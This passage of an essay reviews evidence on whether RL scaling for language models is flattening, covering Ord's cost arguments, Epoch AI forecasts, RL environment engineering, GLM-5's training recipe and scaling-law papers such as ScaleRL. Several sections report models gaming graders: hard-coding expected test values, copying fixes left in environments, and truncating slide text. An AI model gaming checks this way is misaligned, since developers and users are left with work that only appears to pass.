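Longer answers could make added RL compute less effective. Suppose answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, as it roughly did for R1-Zero. Total tokens then grow with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If performance depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute improves performance half as much as it would if answers stayed the same length. Ord did this calculation after a reader pointed out the problem, and he agreed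 that his original explanation didn't quite fit. The calculation explains only part of the gap he sees between RL and pretraining, and the effect may be partly avoidable, since developers can limit answer length during training.

Ord's best guess is that RL makes models much better at the tasks developers train on and only a little better at others. Pretraining taught models about fashion and the Ming dynasty without anyone aiming for it, so a better score on one subject usually meant improvement in many others. By contrast, DeepMind's game-playing systems of the 2010s became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. If RL on language models is similar, a tenfold increase in RL compute improves models overall even less than the AIME charts suggest, because mathematics is one of the subjects developers chose to train on.

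### The end of the cheap increases

A shallow slope mattered little while RL was a tiny part of the training budget. Set the compute for pretraining at 1 unit, and consider what happens to the total as RL grows tenfold at a time:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
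| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, every row gives the same improvement, equivalent to using about three times as many tokens per answer. The first row is his illustration of the step from o1 to o3, which was inexpensive compared with tripling the tokens, because that would have tripled the cost of serving the model. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched its Grok 4 model with a chart suggesting that the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, which puts it at the start of the third row. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

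Epoch AI forecast this constraint in May 2025. It calculated that RL compute would probably catch up with the largest total training runs by 2026 if it kept growing tenfold every three to five months, and would then grow only as fast as those runs, about fourfold a year. Both figures are growth rates of training compute, though some press reports have presented them as rates of improvement in performance. On capabilities, Epoch AI said only that progress "may slow down" afterwards.

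Epoch AI put R1's RL stage at about $6 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and the largest training runs at more than $10^{26}$, a gap of about 2.2 factors of ten. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it gains three factors of ten a year while the largest runs gain 0.6, so it catches up about 11 months after R1's release in January 2025. With tenfold growth every three or five months, it catches up in eight or 15 months instead. If Epoch AI's estimate for R1 was ten times too high, catching up would take only about five months longer.

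The starting point was uncertain. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored impressively after an RL stage that used less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining, because it had first learned to imitate the output of another reasoning model. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a model's scores how much RL it has had. Epoch AI also warned that a shortage of suitable problems could halt the growth before a lack of compute did.

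Together, the forecast and Ord's slope suggest that the change could be sharp. Three tenfold increases in RL compute in a year would add about 50 points on a test like the AIME, if scores had that much room to rise, while a fourfold increase would add about 10. The budget limit holds even if Ord's slope is wrong.

Ord's most dramatic figure, that another step like those between GPT models would take a million times more RL compute, is much less secure. The steps from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites two estimates, one of them from a study of board games, that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. That is three tenfold increases, and his rule doubles the number to six for RL, which makes a million. For a model like Grok 4, he calculates that xAI would have to replace every processor in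 its data centre with five data centres of the same size, then run them on five years of the world's electricity.

Errors in such a chain multiply. ScaleRL showed a slope twice as steep as GRPO's. If RL's slope improved that much, the required increase in compute would fall from a millionfold to a thousandfold. That would still be extremely expensive, but a company could approach it over several years of growth in computing and efficiency.

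### Paying for longer answers

Ord also argues that RL's main effect has been to let models make good use of longer chains of thought. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that he assumes was its base, usually called Sonnet 3.6. When he plotted accuracy against answer length, the earlier model was only slightly below the reasoning model's trend line. Most of the improvement came from longer answers, up to about 30 times as long.

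On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, RL added 6 points at a fixed answer length, and longer answers added another 28, or 82% of the total gain. Longer answers accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 92% on a mock AIME. An earlier Epoch AI analysis attributed about half the gain to each, but it measured RL's effect alone by switching off the reasoning model's thinking, and that model's answers were still about twice as long as the base model's.

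These percentages show where the costs arise. They don't show that Anthropic could have had most of the gain without RL, because the earlier model hadn't learned to use an answer 30 times as long. Epoch AI agrees that RL works largely by making longer outputs useful, but adds that it also lets models complete tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. The square-root rule therefore applies only where either more RL or more tokens could reach the same score.

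A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. Ord says that the leading companies already spent more on running models than on training them.

Epoch AI disputes how long that burden lasts, estimating that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year as smaller models learn from larger ones, reasoning becomes more concise, and software and chips improve. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. At tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two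 years later.

The trend may overstate how good the cheaper models are, since they tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. It also doesn't lower the price of the newest abilities when they first appear, so someone who always wants the best model could face a high bill every year, even as last year's abilities become cheap. Epoch AI's reply answers the claim that the burden is permanent, but leaves Ord's point about the cost of advancing the frontier largely unanswered.

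Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions whether the rising costs are a bad sign. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026), he argues that a model can use more compute because it is doing larger tasks or because it is working less efficiently, and that only the second should count as inference scaling.

Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and a model does one-hour tasks for $5. Its successor does four-hour tasks for $20. The cost per task has quadrupled, but it is still 5% of what the expert would charge, and this kind of progress could continue for a long time. If the four-hour task cost $160, the model's cost would have risen from 5% to 40% of the expert's, and one or two more such steps would make it more expensive than the expert. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the cheaper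 kind, though the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were probably an exception. He invented the curves in his essay to illustrate the distinction, so they aren't evidence for that view.

His distinction suggests testing whether the cost of running the best models grows faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. Ord had tried something similar with METR's data and concluded that costs might be growing faster. He described the result as "weak evidence of a noisy trend" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), which Toby Tremlett hosted with him on the Effective Altruism Forum. Epoch AI adds that his data included each model only when it was at the frontier, and so missed the later fall in cost. There is still no good cost data for testing Greenblatt's main claim or Ord's.

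### Ord's narrower claim

Ord has softened his conclusion since October 2025. His original essay ended by suggesting that "we may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, and expected one more jump from a further tenfold increase in RL compute. In a revision a month later, he changed this to "may be losing" and allowed for a jump or two from increases of 10 or 100 times.

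Commenters had pointed out that AI could keep improving even if this one source weakened, and Ord largely agrees. In the 2026 discussion, he said he was describing the limits of current ways to use more compute, and that a series of new ways might each take over as the last ran out. He didn't expect companies to stop scaling RL, and suggested they might balance pretraining, RL and inference in a ratio of perhaps 3 to 1 to 2. Overall, he estimated that adding compute, which had driven much of AI progress since 2020, would become about half as important, though not by a constant factor, and that researchers' ideas would then matter more.

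This version of the view is compatible with rapid progress, and with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress sped up for reasons other than faster growth in compute. That finding does contradict the reading of Ord's original essay as a claim that AI progress as a whole was about to stall.

The narrower claim is also harder to test. Ben West, a participant in the discussion, asked whether a straight capability trend through the end of 2026 would mean developers had found a new way to scale. Ord expected only a slight slowdown that year, and said METR's time horizons might keep rising partly because developers were spending more on inference. A benchmark that ignores cost could miss the problem he describes, so a steady trend would count against him only if there were evidence that the cost of each task, as a share of what a person would charge, had also held steady.

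## The view that steady engineering keeps paying

Ord's slope describes how much performance a developer gains by adding compute to a fixed training method. Developers also keep improving the tasks, the graders and the training software. Researchers who expect steady progress think this work can keep raising performance without another idea on the scale of o1.

Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, gave the basic argument to Patel in 2025. He said that RL in language models "has finally worked", because there was now proof that an algorithm could reach expert human performance and reliability with the right feedback loop. On this account, most of the remaining work is building feedback loops for more kinds of tasks. Douglas said the proof was conclusive only in competitive programming and mathematics, and that models had yet to show they could work alone for long. He forecast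 that within about a year software agents would do close to a day of a junior engineer's work.

That forecast proved too cautious for at least one kind of work, large software tasks that are easy to verify. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt set AI agents to work on two very large software projects. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code quality was low.

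Comparing successive releases helps separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 share a base model, as do OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so the later model's gains in each pair come entirely from post-training. Post-training includes imitation of good examples as well as RL, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

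### What the engineers work on

An RL environment consists of a task, the tools and setting the model works in, and a grader that scores the attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe typical examples. One contains a software project with a known bug, and its grader runs tests that only a working repair should pass. Another is a clone of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. The first environments covered mathematics and code, but demand is now growing quickly for environments that cover office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

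New environments seem to help most in the domain they cover. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) attributes the model's dramatic improvement in cybersecurity to a large number of cybersecurity environments, which Anthropic may not have used in such quantity before. This is an inference from outside Anthropic. The post attributes the model's broader but more modest gains to a larger pretraining run.

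Harder environments continue to provide a training signal as the model improves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to solve a new task at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Larger groups of attempts make harder tasks usable. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of containing at least one success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance.

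A grader that the model can cheat is worse than a weak one. On software tasks, a model may find the fix in a later version of the project left in the environment. Douglas described models that worked out what a test was checking and wrote the expected values straight into the program. Suppose one of four attempts solves the task, another cheats, and the grader passes only those two. GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +1, so the update reinforces the cheating as much as the solution. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that closing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking, and that resistance to cheating was the most important mark of quality.

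Other engineers work on keeping the processors busy. In the simplest arrangement, the model generates a batch of attempts, and the update can't start until the slowest one finishes. If each attempt has its own processor, and 31 attempts take ten minutes while one takes three hours, the processors are busy less than 9% of the time. Asynchronous RL runs generation and training on separate processors. New attempts start while others are still running, and the training software updates the model whenever enough have finished. Since generation uses most of the compute in RL, reducing idle time can make a run much cheaper.

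Longer attempts with tools let the model run its code, read the error message and try again, which gives it feedback long before the final grade. They also fill its context, the text it can take into account at once, with old search results and program output. Some remedies for this need no training. The Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University tested their open model GLM-5 on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions. Hiding all but the five most recent rounds of tool results raised its accuracy from 55.3% to 62.0%. Clearing the tool history as well whenever the context grew too long raised it to 75.9%.

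### GLM-5, stage by stage

The technical report for that model, *GLM-5* (2026), describes how these pieces were combined. Training began with 28.5 trillion tokens of text, with long documents and software work concentrated in the later part. That part included about 10 million pairs, each matching a reported software problem with the code change submitted for it. The model then learned to imitate examples of conversation, reasoning and agent work. When an example contained a mistake, the team kept the mistake in the text but excluded it from the loss, so that the model learned to recover from errors without learning to make them.

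The first RL stage covered reasoning, with a roughly even mix of mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools. For mathematics and science, the team chose problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve, so the problems were probably solvable. The team used a modified version of GRPO with 32 attempts per problem.

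At this stage, a software detail made performance collapse within a few RL steps. To save computation, GLM-5 attends only to the 2,048 earlier tokens that seem most relevant to the current one. The fast routines for selecting them could return slightly different tokens for the same input, so the copy of the model that generated an answer and the copy that learned from it didn't quite match. The team fixed this by switching to a slower library function that always returns the same result.

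The team then trained the model on agent tasks, using more than 10,000 environments built from real software projects in nine programming languages, along with command-line tasks and web-research questions. An automated pipeline installed each project, determined how to run its tests and identified the tests that a correct repair should turn from failing to passing. Because training was asynchronous, some attempts came from outdated versions of the model. The team discarded attempts that had begun under too old a version and ignored individual tokens whose probability had changed too much since the model generated them. It also discarded attempts that failed because the environment had crashed, which would otherwise have taught the model that a sound approach was bad.

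A third RL stage trained the model on general conversation and writing, using fixed rules, learned reward models and language-model judges. The team included answers written by human experts because training only on model-written answers had tended to produce verbose, formulaic prose.

Training for one skill can erode another, so the final stage used distillation, in which one model learns to match another's output. The models from the end of earlier stages served as teachers. GLM-5 wrote an answer, and the software compared the probability that the teacher and GLM-5 each gave to every token $y_t$:

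$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}$$

This replaces the advantage in the RL update. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and GLM-5 gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the advantage is −1.39. Every token now provides a training signal, so a single answer per problem is enough, and Ord's limit of one bit per attempt doesn't apply. However, training the teachers still takes ordinary RL.

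| Test | Kind of task | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 I | Contest mathematics | 92.9 | 92.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 85.7 | 86.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 73.8 | 77.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 41.0 | 56.2 |
| Tool-Decathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 23.8 | 39.2 |
| CyberGym | Cybersecurity | 23.5 | 43.2 |

GLM-5 scored about the same as GLM-4.7 on contest mathematics and science questions, where GLM-4.7 was already strong, and much higher on agent work, where the team had added most of its environments. This pattern is consistent with environments driving progress, but it is weak evidence because GLM-5 also has more pretraining data and about twice as many parameters as GLM-4.5, the first model in the series, and the scores don't show what each change contributed. The recipe does show that a competitive 2026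 model can be built largely from existing methods. GRPO was two years old, the sparse attention came from DeepSeek, and the distillation method came from earlier papers.

Other developers split the work further. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* describes a recipe that spread during 2026, in which the developer trains a specialist model for each domain and then distils them all into one general model. Xiaomi introduced the method with about six specialists, and DeepSeek's V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten. Developers train specialists partly because training on everything in a single RL run eventually makes some skills worse as others improve, and partly because separate teams can build them at the same time.

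Nvidia found that the method worked poorly when combining specialists from very different training pipelines. It may not be essential, since Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 without it. Many smaller choices are also unsettled. Timbers recalled that GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 both change the sampling temperature during training, but one report advises starting high and the other starting low. Disagreements like this suggest that developers haven't finished tuning the existing method, though some of the choices may hardly matter.

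### Why better environments need not mean faster progress

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt argued that better RL environments had probably driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024. The existing trend therefore already included gains from better environments, and would have been slower without them. He was replying to people who had told him in 2025 that companies had scaled up RL compute with poor environments, and that progress would surge once they bought good ones.

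Suppose a capability index rises by 12 points a year, 4 of them because of better environments. If environments improve as much next year as they did last year, they will again contribute 4 of the 12 points. Expecting a 16-point rise would count those 4 points twice. For the index to rise by more than 12 points, environments would have to improve faster than before, and progress from every other source would have to not slow.

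The same reasoning counts against a stall. If environments stopped improving, the index would still gain 8 points. Progress has always come from a series of advances that each ran its course, so neither the end of one nor the arrival of another is a sign of a stall or a take-off. However, losing the environments could reduce the gain by more than their 4 points, because data and compute work together. A company that added processors without suitable new tasks would waste many of those processors.

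Greenblatt considered several ways he might be wrong. Companies might have only just begun to take environment quality seriously, but he thought the extra effort would come out of other work that was nearly as productive, as it had in the past. Models might soon build environments for themselves, but he expected this to help gradually, because they would be useful assistants long before they could do the job alone. Companies might also be mishandling their largest training runs and soon stop doing so. He estimated that even if this were equivalent to four times as much compute, it would be worth only about half a year of progress, and he expected companies to mishandle the next, larger runs too.

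He accepted that advances could peter out and the trend could end. He counted perhaps two breakthroughs in 20 years that had massively broken the trend: large-scale deep learning and possibly generative pretraining. He said a steady supply of advances was possible because effort was growing exponentially, so his argument gives much less reason to expect steady progress if spending on AI research levels off.

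By 2026, several models had beaten his forecasts, and he had changed his prediction for that year's progress from slightly slower than 2025's to much faster. His reasons included a large increase in training compute, probably mostly for pretraining, and better software for managing agents on large tasks. They didn't include a sudden improvement in environments, so his narrower argument still held, though he raised his opinion of how well RL works.

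In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) agrees that engineering can deliver rapid progress, and in March he expected a year or more of it, but he thinks the trend will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's loss on a test set, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together. He says over 90% of the challenge in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other things. As systems become more complex, each further improvement takes more work. His idea of steady progress therefore differs from Greenblatt's, in which task length keeps doubling.

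### What can keep growing, and what it costs

Labs look unlikely to run out of money for environments soon. Most prices Barber and Denain heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, though rare software tasks reached $20,000. SemiAnalysis reports that a simple website clone costs about $20,000 and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000, but each clone can support many tasks. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $1,000 per task, that would buy a million tasks, about 100 times the number of software environments used for GLM-5. OpenAI's projected research compute bill for 2026 was about $19 billion, so environments are still a small part of the cost of a frontier model.

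Good tasks are also cheap relative to the computation they use. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task in each training run, or $2,400 over five runs, so saving a few hundred dollars on a task makes little sense if it produces a worse model. Their company builds environments, so they have an interest in this conclusion, and the figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Using GLM-5's 32 attempts lowers the five-run total to $1,200, and $15 was the retail price of Grok 4's output; retail prices normally exceed a developer's own cost. Greenblatt's rougher estimate for a hard software task ranged from $10 to $1,000. Most of these figures still justify paying at least a few hundred dollars for a good task.

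Skilled supervision is harder to buy. Environment suppliers said they could find experts, but that checking the experts' work was the main obstacle to expansion, partly because contractors may secretly have a language model write the task. Demand is still rising quickly. The data company Scale AI said that RL made up more than half of its training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

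Automatic construction could remove much of this labour. In GLM-5's pipelines, an early example, agents wrote thousands of command-line tasks and their tests, and revised them to remove loopholes. Erdil and colleagues expected the leading companies to move instead towards fewer tasks, built by full-time experts. Which approach proves right depends largely on whether models can distinguish sound environments from flawed ones. Greenblatt thought in 2026 that this was hard to verify, but he was unsure how much damage a large share of flawed environments would do.

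Inference compute can grow as well. In his 2026 lecture at Stanford, Brown called reasoning models "a new dimension for scaling". Training costs had risen quickly, but answering a question without reasoning still cost less than a penny, so there was plenty of room to spend more on each answer. He said that agent systems already worked for days or weeks and that developers could go much further. Liu's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on the talk, adds that it matters how the extra compute is used. Sampling many answers and taking the most common one raised an older model's score on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 samples. A long chain of thought can build on earlier steps, though it can also waste computation or lead the model to a wrong answer.

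Brown's view doesn't answer Ord's objection that somebody has to pay for those tokens every time. Brown suggested that capabilities costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold fall. If costs instead fell five- to tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's very rough estimate, the same job would cost $100,000 to $200,000 next year.

### Where automatic grading ends

Douglas thought that AI was more likely to help win a Nobel Prize than to write a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more steps that someone can check. Even in programming, a test suite checks whether a program works but not whether another engineer could maintain it. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same tests even though some are much better designed.

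In a 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt explained that models benefit in two ways when a task is easy to check. Developers can train on the task, and the model can test its own work as it goes, so an early mistake needn't ruin what follows. He estimated that models had a 50% chance of completing easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided the tasks needed no new ideas. This was about 20 times the length they could manage on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected about four times.

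Model-based graders can extend training to work that tests can't check, but they are least reliable on qualities such as appearance, where developers need them most. The GLM-5 team used an agent, for evaluation only, to click through web pages and judge whether each feature worked. Its verdicts matched human experts' on 94% of 130 items, and most of the disagreements were about how the page looked. In a separate RL run on slide design, which used rules to measure the layout, the model learned to cut off text that didn't fit and to manipulate the spacing, so the team had to rewrite the slide-rendering software.

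Gains on tasks that developers can grade may also fail to carry over to tasks they can't. Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz that RL produces some generalisation but has "fundamental limitations". Greenblatt found that judgement, such as choosing which idea to pursue or recognising a poor result, was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. He suspected that judgement came mainly from pretraining or from RL in the same domain. When he set agents to improve an already well-optimised AI system, they made about as much progress as an expert would in somewhere between a few days and a little over a week, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

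## Do RL scaling curves flatten, and what moves the ceiling?

Ord and the researchers who expect steady engineering gains disagree partly about the shape of the scaling curve. Outsiders can't settle this from company charts, because they can't repeat the runs or change one part of the method. Controlled experiments allow both, at smaller scale. The largest published set of such experiments, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour.

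Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held out for testing. Every 100 training steps, the team sampled 16 answers to each held-out problem and recorded the average pass rate. They first tested single changes in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL. Next they removed one component of the recipe at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they ran a version of the full recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours on the 8-billion-parameter model and about half that on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model.

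The results followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the RL compute spent so far, $R(C)$ is the pass rate at that point, and $R_0$ is the pass rate before RL. $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint. A lower $C_{\text{mid}}$ or, past the midpoint, a higher $B$ brings the model near the same ceiling with less compute. The law assumes a fixed model and fixed training data.

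### What moved the ceiling

The larger runs give the clearest comparison:

| Run | Ceiling $A$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch size 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens, up from 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

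The larger model raised the ceiling most and passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute, measured in GPU-hours. Longer answers and larger batches each added 3.5 points but took more than four times as much compute to reach the midpoint. A developer can therefore raise the ceiling without a new algorithm, but may need a much longer run to benefit. With small batches, scores on other tests stopped improving early, even while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

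Some technical details also moved the ceiling. As with GLM-5, the software that generated answers didn't quite match the software used to train on them. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, from one that clipped updates much as GRPO does to one called CISPO also raised the ceiling by a large margin. With CISPO, the model still learns from tokens whose probability has changed a lot, but their weight is limited.

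Other common choices mostly affected efficiency. These included how to average the loss over long and short answers, how to normalise advantages, and whether to penalise length. The team also adopted a form of asynchronous training in which the processors that generate answers switch to each updated model immediately, even partway through an answer. It reached about the same ceiling as the usual form, but faster, because processors spent less time idle. At a fixed batch size, having the model attempt each problem 32 times instead of 8 also made little difference. But *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts rises with the compute budget before levelling off, so the choice may matter more in bigger runs.

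The division between ceiling and efficiency is less clear than this suggests. When Khatri and colleagues removed components one at a time from the finished recipe, nearly all the ceilings stayed within 0.02 of one another, about as much as identical runs vary. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in these tests, though it still helped Scout. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the fitted ceiling in the early tests, yet the paper's summary lists the choice of problems among the factors that mainly affect efficiency. A component's effect on the ceiling evidently depends on what else is in the recipe. The fitted ceilings from the early tests are also less certain because those runs were short.

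Some runs stopped improving because training broke down. The team's starting method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were hitting the length limit, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000. Anyone who had tested only those two methods might have concluded that more RL training would bring little improvement. ScaleRL kept improving well beyond that point on the same model and problems, using only methods that other researchers had already published.

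### Why short experiments can pick the wrong method

Suppose two training methods both start from a pass rate of 0.2 and have $B = 1$. Method 1 learns quickly, with $A = 0.60$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 1$. Method 2 has a higher ceiling but learns more slowly, with $A = 0.75$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 4$. The unit of compute doesn't matter.

| Compute $C$ | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
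| 4 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

At $C = 1$, method 1 scores $0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.40$ and method 2 scores $0.2 + 0.55/5 = 0.31$. The curves cross where $0.4/(1 + 1/C) = 0.55/(1 + 4/C)$, which gives $C = 7$. A research group with only 4 units of compute will correctly report that method 1 is better, but a company that adopts it for a run of 64 units will score about 12 points lower than it would have with method 2.

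This problem is separate from the noise that Hochlehnert and colleagues found in small-scale papers. Repeating each run with 20 random seeds would only make the group more confident in the wrong choice. Because so many papers report small gains on short runs, researchers may also have rejected some methods that would have done better at scale. In ScaleRL, larger batches and longer answers both behaved like method 2, starting slowly and overtaking later.

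Khatri and colleagues recommend comparing fitted ceilings first and efficiency second, but fitting a ceiling requires a run long enough to show where the curve is heading. A run of 16,000 GPU-hours occupies 80 GPUs for more than eight days, and testing eight components that way takes 128,000 GPU-hours, which few university groups could manage.

### How far ahead a fitted curve can forecast

ScaleRL's forecasts were accurate. The team fitted the law to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and the next 50,000 followed the predicted curve closely. For Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

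But most of the improvement had already happened when these forecasts began. The fitted values imply that the longest run had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Scout had made about 90% of its eventual gain when its forecast began. It is easier to predict that a nearly level curve will stay nearly level than to predict when a rising one will flatten.

The estimated ceiling still depended on the formula. Pretraining curves are usually fitted with a power law, in which the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute. When the team fitted a power law to the longest run, using data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Leaving out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the run did level off near 0.65.

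A sigmoid can look much like a straight line before it bends. In the example above, method 2 gains 22.5 points as compute rises from 0.4 to 4, and another 22.5 as it rises from 4 to 40. The next tenfold increase adds only 4.5, but a researcher who stopped at 40 might well expect another 22.5. OpenAI's o1 chart covers only two tenfold increases in RL compute, so the straight line Ord read from it doesn't rule out a bend soon afterwards.

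In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a sigmoid with a straight line in log compute on the same runs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once with 5,000 coding problems added. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

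Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Both runs used the same model and algorithm, so a modest change in the training problems can affect whether a curve has started to bend. Forecasts to about twice the compute were reliable for mathematics tests and for the average of five tests, but much less reliable for coding and planning. Such a fit is not a sound basis for predicting the effect of a hundredfold increase in compute.

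The fitted ceilings were even less dependable. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the mixed run had a fitted ceiling of 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with it measured in training steps. The model had already reached 36.7% by step 200, so the first fit implied a possible gain of about 12 more points and the second about one. For the mathematics run on the same test, the fitted ceiling was 100%, with a midpoint more than a million GPU-hours away. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating such numbers as long-run limits. They also derived both curve shapes from a simplified model in which RL shifts probability between ways of solving a problem, and found that each is an approximation that holds over a limited stretch of training. A good fit therefore gives little reason to extend either curve far.

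### A law without a lower ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found no ceiling below a perfect score. They applied GRPO to 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and tested them on 500 held-out mathematics problems. Their "test loss" $L$ is the share of problems the model gets wrong, which is unrelated to pretraining loss. It followed

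$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $E(N)$ sets the level of the curve for a model of that size, and $k(N)$ sets how fast errors fall as compute grows. $K_{\max}$ and $N_0$ are constants.

Progress under this law can still take a great deal of compute. If $k$ is 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 21% of the remaining errors. Halving the errors, for example by going from 60% to 80% correct, takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as much compute.

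The paper does report that the benefit of increasing model size saturates. A model with $N = N_0$ learns at half the maximum rate $K_{\max}$, one four times that size at 80%, and one eight times that size at 89%. Larger models still learned more from the same compute in most comparisons, but the advantage grew slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. When compute was limited, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one because it could complete more training steps with the same compute.

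Constants fitted to the smaller models predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's rate of learning well, and the same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. However, the constants depend on which test is used. All the models were dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token, and all the training was on mathematics.

These results are compatible with ScaleRL's ceilings if Tan and colleagues stopped their runs before the curves began to flatten. Those runs used up to roughly $10^{20}$ operations, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1's RL stage. When the ScaleRL team fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, the fit also gave a ceiling of 100%. But the two papers used different models, problems and measures of compute, so this explanation is only plausible.

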